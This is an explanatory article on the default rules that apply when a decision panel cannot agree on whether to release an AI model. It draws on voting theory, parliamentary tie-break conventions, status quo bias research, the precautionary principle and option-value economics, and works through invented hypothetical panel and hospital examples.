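# Default Decisions When There Is No Consensus on Releasing an AI System

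## What a default for failed consensus is

A default for failed consensus is a rule, set in advance, that determines what happens if a group that must decide together does not agree. Legislatures, company boards and international committees all rely on such rules, written or unwritten. People who must jointly decide whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system also need one, and their options differ a good deal in how easy they are to undo.

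Suppose a developer has trained a new language model, a program that produces text and computer code in reply to written requests, and has asked a panel of nine to decide what to do with it. Six members come from the company: two safety researchers, a security engineer, two product managers and a lawyer. The other three are a public-health official, a civil-liberties advocate and the owner of a small software firm that builds on freely available models. The panel can hold the model back, give hosted access to it, or publish its weights openly. An option needs six votes to pass. At the deadline, noon on Friday, four members want hosted access, three want to hold the model back, and two want open weights.

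Real releases involve a similar mix of judges. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) lists internal safety review, compliance constraints and outside experts' criteria among the checks before a high-stakes deployment, and notes that there may be no single model configuration that satisfies everyone.

### What the panel can choose

Deployment means releasing an AI system for use, whether as a bare model or as part of an application or service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also counts internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff can use the model, and notes that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. A developer can therefore withhold a model from the public and still use it heavily, and the model the panel is considering may already be writing the developer's code.

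With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the developer can change the model, restrict it or cut users off. A decision to deploy a model this way must also specify the setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of opening a system to 1,000 beta users through a chat console, which is a much smaller step than opening it to the world, though both are hosted access.

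A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Publishing open weights means letting anyone download those numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and modify the model without asking the developer.

A staged release gives access first to a thousand testers, then to business customers, then to the public, and perhaps ends with the release of the weights. The panel must decide before each step and can fail to agree each time, so every step needs a default. By the time the panel considers business customers, the status quo (the state in force when a dispute begins) is a system that a thousand people already use.

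### Why "no decision" has a result

If the panel has not reached consensus by Friday afternoon, the same nine votes can lead to different outcomes depending on the default. If the developer needs the panel's approval before any release, the model is not released, which is what three of the nine members wanted. If the developer is free to release unless the panel stops it, it may release the model in any form it likes, including the one that only two members supported.

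The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) illustrates the point with a five-member county council that must decide whether shops may sell alcohol. Four members split evenly, and the chair can vote or abstain. Suppose alcohol sales are illegal and the proposal would legalise them. If a tie leaves the law unchanged, sales stay illegal when the chair abstains. If a tie carries the proposal, abstaining legalises sales, and the chair has to vote no to prevent it.

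Every formula for joint decisions must therefore include what Ostrom calls a "no agreement" condition. She distinguishes four types, listed here with what each would mean for the panel: the existing state continues (the model stays in internal use), everyone gets nothing (the model is shut down even for the developer's own staff), chance decides (the panel draws lots among the three options), or an outside rule or decision maker settles the matter (the panel passes the file to an arbitrator).

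The choice of default can matter even when a group might still reach a deal. Ostrom reports laboratory experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott (1979) that simulated the allocation of landing slots at airports. Committees had to decide unanimously, under one of three defaults: the old allocation continued, slots were assigned at random, or an outside rule took slots from those with the most and gave them to those with few or none. The default strongly affected the committees' final allocations. The size of the effect may differ for AI releases, because the publication of weights is harder to divide than landing slots. Ostrom's complaint about theory does apply to AI releases. She says that very few analysts of unanimity state which default they assume, and she suspects that this assumption explains many of their results.

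### Consensus, majorities and vetoes

Unanimity means that every member agrees. Consensus is usually looser. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, makes decisions. The group has consensus when everyone is satisfied enough to have no specific objection left, even if some would have preferred another option. The Task Force settles for "rough consensus", which lets the chair go ahead over a remaining objection once the group has properly considered it and found it answered or too slight to stop the work. Requiring full agreement would let one person halt everything by repeatedly saying "No!"

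Some deadlocks result from how the question is asked. Resnick imagines a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, hears objections, asks about format B, hears more, and concludes that the group is stuck. He would rather the chair asked who cannot live with format A, and why. The panel's split of four, three and two records only first preferences. If the two supporters of open weights can live with hosted access, then hosted access has the six votes it needs and the default does not apply. Resnick also warns that members who give in from exhaustion, or who trade away their objections, have not reached consensus, because the objections still stand. This warning applies to any group with a deadline.

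Consensus can also fail because the list of options leaves out one that everyone would accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* considers a service that sends 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. This mixture may meet every party's limit on total risk when neither model alone would. Such a mixture works for hosted access, where the developer directs the traffic, but not for a model whose weights are public, because nobody directs its traffic.

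A majority is more than half of the votes. The *frequently asked questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of meeting procedure, give the example of 9 votes out of 17. A supermajority is any required share above one half, such as two thirds. The manual does not allow rounding, so 67 votes out of 101 fall short of two thirds. A veto is the power of one member to prevent a decision, and under unanimity every member has one. A veto leaves the fallback in place, so vetoing a motion to release a model keeps it unreleased, and vetoing a motion to withdraw a released model keeps it in use.

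A tie differs from a missed threshold. Suppose the panel votes yes or no on hosted access alone. If one member abstains and the rest split four to four, one more vote would settle it under simple majority rule. If the panel votes five to four in favor, hosted access has a majority but still fails because the rule requires six votes. A default rule that covers only ties would not apply to the five-to-four vote.

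The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. If five members vote for hosted access, two vote against and two abstain, the proposal passes under a rule that requires two thirds of the votes cast, since five out of seven is enough. It fails under a rule that requires two thirds of the members, because abstaining then has the same effect as voting no, as Robert's Rules of Order explains.

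### The parts of a default rule

A complete default rule specifies a trigger, a fallback, the people it binds, an expiry, and a power to override. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) contains all five. It governs committees of member states' representatives that vote on the detailed measures the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses to put EU laws into effect. Under the regulation's main procedure, the Commission must adopt a measure if a weighted majority of the committee votes for it, and may not adopt it if a weighted majority votes against.

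The trigger is the event that puts the default into effect: a tie, a missed threshold, a veto or a deadline. In the EU procedure it is "no opinion", meaning that neither side has the required majority. Whether the trigger occurs can also depend on how silence is counted. When an EU committee votes in writing, a member who neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the time limit counts as having agreed, although any member can normally end the written vote and force a meeting. If the panel adopted the same rule, a member who missed an email could be counted as the sixth vote for open weights.

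The fallback is the state of affairs that the default puts in place. After "no opinion", the Commission may generally adopt its measure, so the choice is left to one party. The Commission may not adopt the measure if it concerns taxation, financial services or the protection of human, animal or plant health or safety. Individual laws can also rule out adoption after "no opinion", as *Article 30 Committee procedure* (2015), a provision in a separate EU law, does.

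A fallback that blocks a measure at one stage can be followed by one that permits it at the next. The European Commission can take a blocked measure to an appeal committee, and if that committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may in most cases adopt the measure. According to Parltrack, a database of EU legislative procedures, the appeal committee discussed 12 draft measures in health and consumer policy in 2018 and delivered no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted 11, so the first block only delayed those measures, though this is a small sample from a single year.

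A default also binds only certain parties. The EU regulation binds the Commission, and the panel's rule binds the developer that set up the panel, but not a rival company with a similar model.

Expiry is the date on which the fallback ends or the group must decide again. Without one, a fallback intended to be short-term can stay in place for years. The EU, for example, allows some urgent measures to take effect before any committee has voted, but for no more than six months unless the underlying law provides otherwise.

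The power to override is the power to set the fallback aside. The Commission can adopt a blocked measure at once to avert serious disruption of farm markets or a risk to the Union's finances. It must then submit the measure immediately to the appeal committee. If that committee delivers no opinion, the measure stays in force, so once the Commission has acted, deadlock preserves the measure instead of blocking it. The final say also matters for AI developers, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them partly on whether they have defined how they make go/no-go decisions.

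The panel could have written either of these rules before it met:

| Part | Rule that holds the model back | Rule that gives hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No option has six votes by noon on Friday | No option has six votes by noon on Friday |
| Fallback | Internal use only | Access for 1,000 testers through a chat console |
| Whom it binds | The developer and its subsidiaries | The developer and its subsidiaries |
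| Expiry | The panel votes again after 60 days | Access closes after 60 days unless six members extend it |
| Override | The company's board, by two thirds | The head of security, who may suspend access at once |

### Why the members disagree

Some disagreements are about facts and probabilities. One of the panel's safety researchers thinks that criminals could use the model to break into hospital networks, and the security engineer thinks this very unlikely. Both would change their minds if a good test contradicted them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so panels should expect such disputes. A fallback that allows time for testing suits this kind of dispute if a useful test exists and somebody runs it. If the problem would show up only with real users, the panel will learn little by withholding the model and might learn more by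 giving a small group access.

The public-health official and the civil-liberties advocate might accept the same forecasts and still disagree because their values differ. The official thinks even a small chance of mass harm rules out release, while the advocate gives great weight to people's freedom to run and inspect a model without a company watching. Ziosi and colleagues find two related questions unresolved in risk management: how to add up harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, and whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. Further tests will not settle these questions. If the default is to wait, the official gets what she wants during the wait, and the advocate could fairly object that nobody agreed to it. A middle option, or a procedure that both accept as fair, may suit them better.

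Members may also disagree because their interests conflict. The owner of the software firm would save money if the weights were public, and the product managers earn a bonus if paid access starts this quarter, so they could agree on every probability and still want different outcomes. If the fallback is what one member wants, that member has little reason to negotiate. A fallback that favours none of them, or an outside arbitrator, may work better in these cases.

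Real disputes mix all three, and members do not always say which one motivates them. Someone who benefits from delay can ask for more tests, and the request will sound like a disagreement about facts. Whoever writes the default must choose it before knowing which kind of dispute will arise.

### Three families of default

A status quo default keeps whatever state was in force when the dispute began. For the panel, the default is internal use. If the model had been on hosted access since the spring, the default would be hosted access.

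A deferral default postpones the choice until a set date or event, or until another body takes it up. It still needs to specify an interim state, meaning whether and how the model is available until then.

A reversibility default selects the option that the group could most easily undo later. A choice is reversible to the degree that the burden of undoing it is small compared with what is at stake.

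On the panel's Friday, all three defaults could have the same result, with the model unreleased and a new date set. Their results differ once a system is in use. Suppose that a year later the panel splits over whether to withdraw a hosted model that several hospitals depend on. A status quo default keeps it running. A deferral default sets a date for a review, but it must also specify whether the hospitals keep the model until then. A reversibility default requires comparing how hard it would be to restore the service after a mistaken shutdown with how hard it would be to repair the harm from mistakenly leaving it on.

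## Which state the decision should fall back to

The hospital dispute needs more detail before we can tell the possible fallbacks apart. Forty hospitals use the developer's hosted model to summarise patient records and to write small programs that move data between their computers. A new test suggests that outsiders could trick the model into writing code that breaks into hospital networks. One safety researcher trusts the test, but the security engineer thinks it is poorly designed. On a motion to withdraw the model, four members vote yes, four vote no and one abstains. The developer has to renew the model's security clearance each year, and the current clearance expires on the 30th.

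### Four fallbacks

"Keep the status quo" and "do nothing" can mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a philosophy paper about biased judgement, separates two senses of "status quo": the current value of the thing in dispute, and whatever results if nobody intervenes. For the hospitals these differ, because somebody must renew the clearance to keep the service as it is. If nobody does, the service ends on the 30th.

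The case for keeping the status quo is that the hospitals have planned around the model, and four of nine members are too few to disrupt those plans. The case for doing nothing is that a panel that can't agree arguably has no authority to order anything, and inaction needs no enforcement. But the result of doing nothing depends on dates and settings that somebody chose for other reasons. If the developer had set the clearance to renew automatically, doing nothing would have kept the model running.

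If the fallback leaves each party free to act, the failed vote binds nobody. The developer may renew the clearance, shut down the service, sign up a hundred more hospitals or publish the weights, and each hospital may stay or leave. Supporters argue that a group that cannot agree on a restriction has no right to impose one. In practice, this fallback leaves most of the choice to the developer.

The lower-commitment state is the option that leaves the most later choices open. The developer might keep the record summaries running for the forty hospitals, switch off code-writing and accept no new customers. The panel could then restore code-writing in an afternoon if the test proves faulty, or withdraw the system entirely if the test proves sound. The hospitals that rely on the small programs could fairly complain that no majority voted for this.

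| Fallback | Model not yet released | Hospital model after the tied vote |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | Internal use continues | Full service continues, and the developer must renew the clearance |
| Do nothing | Internal use continues | Service ends on the 30th |
| Leave each party free | The developer may release it | The developer and each hospital decide for themselves |
| Lower-commitment state | Internal use continues | Summaries continue, code-writing stops, no new customers |

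### Speaker Denison's rule

The Speaker, who chairs the British House of Commons, votes only to break a tie. In July 1867, a motion about fellowships at Trinity College, Dublin, drew 108 votes on each side. Speaker John Evelyn Denison voted against it because, he said, any decision needed the approval of a majority. Later Speakers turned this into a convention, known as Speaker Denison's rule.

*The Speaker’s vote*, from the Parliament of Australia, lists three principles that emerged from the decisions of Commons Speakers. The Speaker votes for further discussion when possible. When further discussion is not possible, no decision should pass without a majority. On an amendment, the Speaker votes to leave the bill in its existing form.

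The rule puts further discussion ahead of the existing position, so it defaults first to deferral and then to the status quo. In February 2011 an Australian Speaker broke a tie in favour of a bill at its second reading, an intermediate stage, because a "no" would have ended the debate. If the panel's chair followed the same practice, she would call another meeting about the hospital model before letting the tie settle anything. The practice transfers less well to a staged release, because giving a thousand testers access has effects of its own, while a second reading only leads to more debate.

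The "existing position" also needs defining, because it can mean a draft bill rather than the law in force. In Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament, the Speaker answers a claim that he and his deputy had used their casting votes to help the government. He says they had voted for the bill as it came from committee and would likewise have opposed the government's own amendments. Two tied votes in Australia in 2012 are a closer parallel to the hospitals. Both were on motions for disallowance, which would have cancelled rules already made. The chair voted "no" both times, so the rules stayed in force.

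Denison's reasoning gives no clear answer about the clearance. If the panel ties on whether to renew it, the service ends under the principle that nothing passes without a majority, but continues under the principle of leaving things as they are. Speakers have not always followed the convention. In 1914 an Australian Speaker used his casting vote to carry a bill through all three readings. Speakers' decisions have varied, according to a passage from the Commons' procedural manual that a member read out in Hansard (1976).

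The argument is about authority, so it does not cover what happens to patients during the extra debate. It also does not justify a rule that keeps the model running when five of the nine members want to withdraw it, since those five are a majority.

### What a status quo tie-break gives up

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In the notation that Hansen (2009) uses in lecture slides of the same title, member i's vote Dᵢ is 1 for option x, −1 for option y and 0 for indifference. A function f turns the votes into a group result, which is also 1, −1 or 0. The conditions are:

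- **Decisiveness:** f gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if two members swap votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every member reverses their vote, the result reverses too, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the result is x or a tie, and one member moves towards x while the others stay put, the result is x.

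The panel's vote shows how the proof works. By anonymity, only the totals matter. Reversing every vote in a four-to-four split with one abstention leaves the totals unchanged, so by neutrality the result must equal its own negative, which means it must be 0. If the member who abstained votes for x instead, positive responsiveness makes x the winner at five to four. Repeating this step covers every larger majority.

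A result of 0 means the group is indifferent, but the model has to be either on or off next month. Denison's rule turns the 0 into "keep". If every member reversed their vote, the result would still be "keep", so the rule violates neutrality. Letting the chair break ties according to her own opinion violates anonymity. A coin toss treats all members equally and both options equally, but it leaves the outcome for forty hospitals to chance.

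Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* includes neutrality among five "standard and attractive" axioms for voting rules. But May's set-up contains only votes, and leaves out the burden of switching, the chance of harm and the difficulty of undoing a choice. Neutrality is compelling when only the votes distinguish the options. If a sudden shutdown would leave hospital staff without records for a week, treating the two options alike ignores that harm.

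A good reason for violating neutrality is therefore a difference between the options themselves. For example, the fact that forty hospitals would lose access to their records is a better reason to keep a service than merely already having it. Stability can also count, because a panel that tossed a coin at every tied monthly meeting might switch the service on and off all year. The theorem covers only two options. With three, as on the panel's first Friday, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case majority rule picks no winner.

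### The pull of the existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people tend to favor an option when it is described as the present arrangement. A status quo default could therefore be harmful, because members may already lean toward the status quo before the default takes effect. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, more than three quarters of them in the first year of a business master's degree. Each question described a decision with two to four options. Some students saw a neutral version in which every option was new, while others saw a version that described one option as the present arrangement. No student answered two versions of the same question, and nobody was paid.

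In one question, a commission had to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When all four options were new, 18% of students chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to highways. When that split was the existing budget, 52% chose it, and when a different split was the existing budget, 16% did. This was one of the largest effects. The effect was smaller for the even split, which 21% chose when all the options were new and 32% chose when it was the existing budget.

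Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and estimated that an option's share was 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share when it was the status quo, and 0.83 × its neutral share when it was an alternative to the status quo. If two options would split a neutral vote evenly, the one already in place would therefore get about 59% and the other about 41%. Being the status quo raises an option's share most when its neutral share is low.

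People showed similar inertia in real choices. Among Harvard employees in 1986, 31% of those who had enrolled in earlier years had the long-established Blue Cross health plan, compared with 9.8% of that year's new enrollees. Age differences and loyalty to a doctor may explain part of the gap, although the gap persisted within each age group. Those explanations don't apply to a national pension scheme for teachers, where only 28% of surveyed members had ever changed how their contributions were split between two funds, even though changing was free.

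In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two online experiments with 311 and 316 participants. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest for the safety budget and weak or absent for the colour of a new car. They also calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported, so its individual percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

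The participants in these experiments answered alone and had nothing at stake, so the figures may not carry over to a panel of specialists. A rough calculation still shows why the bias matters for a default. If each of the nine members independently has an even chance of favouring withdrawal, and withdrawal needs six votes, it passes about 25% of the time. If the 59-to-41 tilt applied to every member, it would pass about 12% of the time. Both the members' judgement and the voting rule would then favour the existing option.

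### Testing a preference for the status quo

Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect this bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their main example was a safe way of raising human intelligence, but the test applies to other quantities that can go up or down. Suppose the proposal is to cut the number of hospitals using the model from forty to twenty, and the product managers object.

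1. The managers judge that a cut to twenty would make things worse overall.
2. Somebody asks them about the opposite change, an increase to sixty.
3. If they think that would also be worse, they must explain why forty is better than the numbers on either side of it.
4. If they cannot, the others have reason to suspect status quo bias.

If a quantity could take many values, only a few of them are points where a small move in either direction makes things worse, and it would be surprising if the current value happened to be one of them. The test is equally useful against members who resist release. A researcher who thinks 500 staff should have access, and that both 100 and 1,000 would be worse, needs to give the same explanation.

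The managers might reply that changing the number in either direction would be disruptive. They could then defend forty without claiming that it is the ideal number. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system, where the cost of conversion could outweigh the benefit. For intelligence, they answer that the disruption happens once while the benefits are permanent. That answer is weaker for a model the developer will replace next year, since the benefits of a better setting may end when the model is replaced.

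The managers might also argue that staying put can be prudent when a change can bring only a small gain and might bring a large loss. Bostrom and Ord object that uncertainty includes unexpectedly good results, and that bad ones may be easier to imagine. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The managers therefore have to say which losses they fear and roughly how likely those are. They also have to count the expected harm of leaving things at forty.

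A stronger defence would be that somebody had already tuned the number. Bostrom and Ord discuss a biological version of this argument, in which evolution has settled a trait such as heart size near its best value, and they warn that it fails when the environment has changed. If last year's trial showed that the support team could monitor at most forty hospitals, the managers can cite that limit to defend the number, but this defence may no longer hold after the new security test.

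Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs and risk together. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent therapy that cancels the loss. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to stop the rise, which suggests that the therapy would have been worth having even without the chemical.

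In the hospital version of the double test, a flood cuts off twenty of the forty hospitals for a year, and the panel admits twenty new ones to keep the total at forty. When the first twenty return, the panel must decide whether to expel twenty hospitals to get back from sixty to forty. Refusing would seem to be evidence that sixty was the better number all along. But by then the new hospitals have come to depend on the model, and expelling them would do harm that never admitting them would not have done. The double test is therefore less reliable when making a choice causes people to depend on it.

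Both tests also apply to a limited range of cases. Bostrom and Ord designed them for continuous quantities and concede that the verdicts are less definite for very large changes. Publishing weights is a single large step, with no slightly smaller or opposite step to compare it with. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof.

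### Who has to justify what

Public-reason liberals hold that anyone who wants to restrict others with a rule must be able to justify it to each person it binds, from that person's own reasonable point of view. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), compares each proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. If some reasonable people would rank the rule below having none, it has no authority over them, and everyone remains free to act. Deep disagreement therefore counts against restrictions. The civil-liberties advocate could use this argument to defend publishing the weights, as long as her objection to a ban is reasonable.

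The argument is strongest against a government that wants to forbid a release. It is weaker against a panel that the developer set up itself, because a company that follows its own panel's advice is using its freedom. It also protects the developer's freedom to shut the service as much as its freedom to continue, so it does little for the hospitals. And a release can harm people who never agreed to it. Liberals generally allow restrictions that prevent harm to others, so the argument depends on whether this model is dangerous enough to restrict, which is the question the panel disagreed on.

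Supporters of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The *Wingspread Statement* (1998), by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners, says the proponent of an activity should bear it. Unlike patients, the developer knows the model well, earns money from it and can pay for tests. Under this rule, the model comes off the network if the developer fails to convince the panel. The *Rio Declaration* (1992), an agreement between governments, is weaker. It only bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

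A tied vote allows the release if the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict it, and blocks the release if the burden lies with those who create the risk. A burden of proof is itself a default rule, since it determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Neither side can therefore justify its preferred fallback by citing the burden of proof without giving a reason for placing the burden there. That reason may differ between hosted summaries and published weights.

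### When precaution points both ways

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every available course, including inaction. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also deprives patients of medicines that would have saved them. Likewise, in the hospital case, keeping the system in service might expose records to thieves, and withdrawing it might cause doctors to miss a dangerous allergy buried in a patient's file. If any possible harm is enough to forbid an option, the panel is not allowed to choose either.

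Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel a loss from the status quo more sharply than an equal gain they forgo. A precautionary panel could therefore favor the status quo while believing it was being careful. It would fear the harms of release until the system launched, and then the harms of withdrawing it.

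Some narrower versions avoid this result. Sunstein himself defends one for irreversible harm. When a loss would be permanent, he argues, it can be worth giving something up to keep the choice open until more is known. How much to give up depends on what we are likely to learn by waiting. He also points out that precautions can be irreversible, since nobody can recover money sunk into a safer technology.

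For catastrophic risks, Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower version of precaution. It recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when the threats are realistic and the decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face alternatives whose worst outcomes are unacceptable. The public-health official could argue that open weights for a model able to break into hospital networks meet these conditions and should be withheld, though the software firm's owner would deny that the lost gains are small. The record summaries probably do not meet the conditions, because hospitals care a great deal about the benefits they would lose, so this version gives no guidance on whether to release them.

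### What the lower-commitment criterion adds

One way to define "lower commitment" precisely is to list, for each option, the states the group could still reach later without excessive difficulty or harm. Option A involves less commitment than option B if A's list contains everything on B's list and something more. A panel that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published them. By this measure, withholding is the lower commitment, whatever the status quo when the dispute begins.

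This criterion gives the kind of reason needed to depart from neutrality, because it rests on a difference between the options themselves. Unlike a status quo default, it can also require change. In the hospital dispute, it favours the restricted service over full service, provided that switching code-writing off is easy to undo and leaving it on might let attackers steal records. It also puts no fixed burden on developers or regulators, because the default depends on which proposal closes off more options.

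The definition leaves several questions open, the first being whose choices count. Publishing a model's weights leaves the developer with fewer choices later but gives everyone else more. The civil-liberties advocate could reasonably argue that open weights preserve more choices than keeping the model on a company's private server. The panel has to decide whether it is protecting its own later choices, the developer's or the public's.

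Reversing a decision also may not undo its effects. The developer can switch off hosted access in a minute, but a patient whose records leaked during that access stays exposed. A panel that considers only whether access can be switched off will call the service reversible and miss this harm. Waiting can't be fully reversed either. A developer that waits until February can no longer publish in January, and a rival may have released a similar model by then. Strictly, every delay closes some option, so the panel needs to decide which losses are too small to matter.

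The decision is hardest when each option closes off a different future. Suppose the choice is between full withdrawal and another year of full service. After a withdrawal, the hospitals may sign long contracts with a competitor, and the developer may disband the team that supported them. After another year of service, the hospitals may have retired their old record systems, which would make a later shutdown far more dangerous. Counting the futures each option leaves open does not help, because anyone can raise the count by describing one choice as several, such as resuming on Monday or resuming on Tuesday. The members have to judge which loss is worse, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons that produced the tie.

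A middle option sometimes avoids the problem. While the hospital service is restricted, the panel can still move to either full service or full withdrawal, so it doesn't have to rank them yet. The release of model weights has no such option. When there is no middle option, the rule needs a further instruction, such as keeping the existing position for 60 days or sending the question to an arbitrator.

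## What is gained and lost by keeping the decision open

A group that postpones a decision gives up the benefits an immediate decision would have brought in the meantime, but it may learn something that changes its decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the added value of being able to act on later information, and they have a method for calculating it. The panel can use this method to check whether a lower-commitment fallback is worth what the panel would give up by choosing it.

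### Why averages mislead

Suppose planners want to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. They do not know how much people will value the forests in twenty years, so they average the plausible values and build the road if it is worth more than that average. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the Paris road to show that planners who substitute averages for uncertain values make irreversible choices too often. He called this the "irreversibility effect". It applies even to planners who do not mind risk and care only about the average result.

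Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing natural land. If the owners leave the land wild this year, they can still build next year, when they know more about what the wild land is worth. If they build this year, anything they learn comes too late. Comparing averages leaves out this advantage of waiting. The 1974 article treated lost flexibility as one more drawback to weigh against the benefits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it never claimed irreversible acts are always wrong.

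Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a related idea to a wide audience in a 1994 book on business investment. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory now or next year has a similar option, which it gives up by building. Dixit and Pindyck therefore include the value of that option in the cost of the factory. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already put the rule in terms of timing: a company should invest only when it expects to lose more money by waiting than the information gained would be worth.

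These results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Economists have disagreed about how well the results apply to matters of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most had recognised, but can fail for decision makers who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

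### The panel's choice in numbers

On the panel's first Friday, the model was still unreleased. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, we can suppose that the members measure benefits and harms in points on a single scale and think the model is safe with probability 0.7.

- Publishing the weights now yields +100 if the model is safe and −200 if it is not.
- Six months of hosted access yields +20 if the model is safe and −10 if it is not, and it reveals which is true.
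- Publishing the weights after six months yields +75 if the model is safe and −200 if it is not. The drop from 100 to 75 is part of the price of delay.

Publishing now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 points on average. Never releasing the model is worth 0, so the panel would publish if it had to choose between the two today.

A hosted trial is worth far more. If the model is safe, the panel gains 20 points during the trial and another 75 by publishing afterwards. If the model is unsafe, the panel loses 10 points and never publishes. The trial's expected value is 0.7 × 95 − 0.3 × 10 = 63.5 points. The panel could also hold the model back for six months while staff test it. If those tests reveal as much as the trial would, the panel publishes only if the model is safe, and holding it back is worth 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 points.

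Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out exactly how much of this value comes from learning. Quasi-option value, the measure that grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of the uncommitted path with learning minus the value of the same path without learning:

QOV = V(uncommitted, with learning) − V(uncommitted, without learning)

Without learning, the panel would still put the chance that the model is safe at 0.7 in six months. Publishing would then be worth 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 200 = −7.5, so the panel would keep the weights back. Hosted access would bring only the 11 points from the trial itself, so its quasi-option value is 63.5 − 11 = 52.5. Holding without learning is worth 0, so the quasi-option value of holding is also 52.5. The two figures match because on both paths the information lets the panel publish a safe model that it would otherwise have kept back.

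Fisher and Hanemann explain quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible choice. Suppose hosted access is unavailable and the panel overlooks the fact that it will learn more later. It values publishing at 10 and holding at 0, so it publishes. A tax of 52.5 would lower the value of publishing to −42.5, and the panel would correctly hold. A panel that has already allowed for learning would count the same benefit twice if it also applied the tax.

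Dixit and Pindyck measure how much the decision maker gains from being able to wait. With hosted access still unavailable, the best plan is worth 52.5 points to a panel that can wait and 10 to one that must decide now or never, a difference of 42.5. This is smaller than the quasi-option value because a panel that could not wait would still get the 10 points from publishing.

Waiting can have a positive quasi-option value and still be the wrong choice. If the panel were 99% sure that the model was safe, the information from the hosted trial would be worth 2 points, since it would remove a 1% chance of losing 200. But the trial would be worth about 94 points in total, while publishing at once would be worth 97. Fisher and Hanemann trace a published dispute about quasi-option value to confusing the value of the information with the net benefit of waiting.

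### When members disagree about the chance of harm

Now suppose the members accept the payoffs but disagree about how likely the model is to be safe. The table gives the average value of each plan for three members.

| Plan | Member at 0.5 | Member at 0.7 | Member at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | −50 | 10 | 40 |
| Hosted trial, then decide | 42.5 | 63.5 | 74 |
| Hold and test, then decide | 37.5 | 52.5 | 60 |
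| Hold and learn nothing, then decide | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Hosted trial that costs 100 if the model is unsafe, then decide | −2.5 | 36.5 | 56 |

If the only options are publishing now and never releasing the model, the member at 0.8 wants to publish and the member at 0.5 strongly objects. When the hosted trial is also an option, both rank it first. They still disagree about whether the model is safe, but they no longer need to settle that on Friday.

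With these payoffs, anyone who puts the chance that the model is safe between one third and about 97% prefers the hosted trial to every other plan, even if tests on a withheld model would be just as informative. Three members of the panel voted to hold the model back and two voted for open weights. If they disagreed only about the facts, the three would have to think the model was probably unsafe, and the two would have to be almost certain it was safe.

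The result depends on the trial doing little harm if the model is unsafe. Suppose a trial of an unsafe model would lose 100 points, because thieves would use the model to steal records that nobody can recover, and that holding the model would teach the panel nothing. The member at 0.8 still wants the trial, which she values at 56. The member at 0.5 values it at −2.5 and prefers to hold, which is worth 0. Members now favor the trial only above about 51%, so two people with nearly the same opinion could vote in opposite ways.

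Useful tests on the withheld model would also end this dispute. Both members would then choose to hold and test, which one values at 60 against 56 and the other at 37.5 against −2.5. People with different forecasts can therefore sometimes agree on a limited release and sometimes on no release, depending on where the information comes from and what must be given up to get it.

### When deferral does not pay

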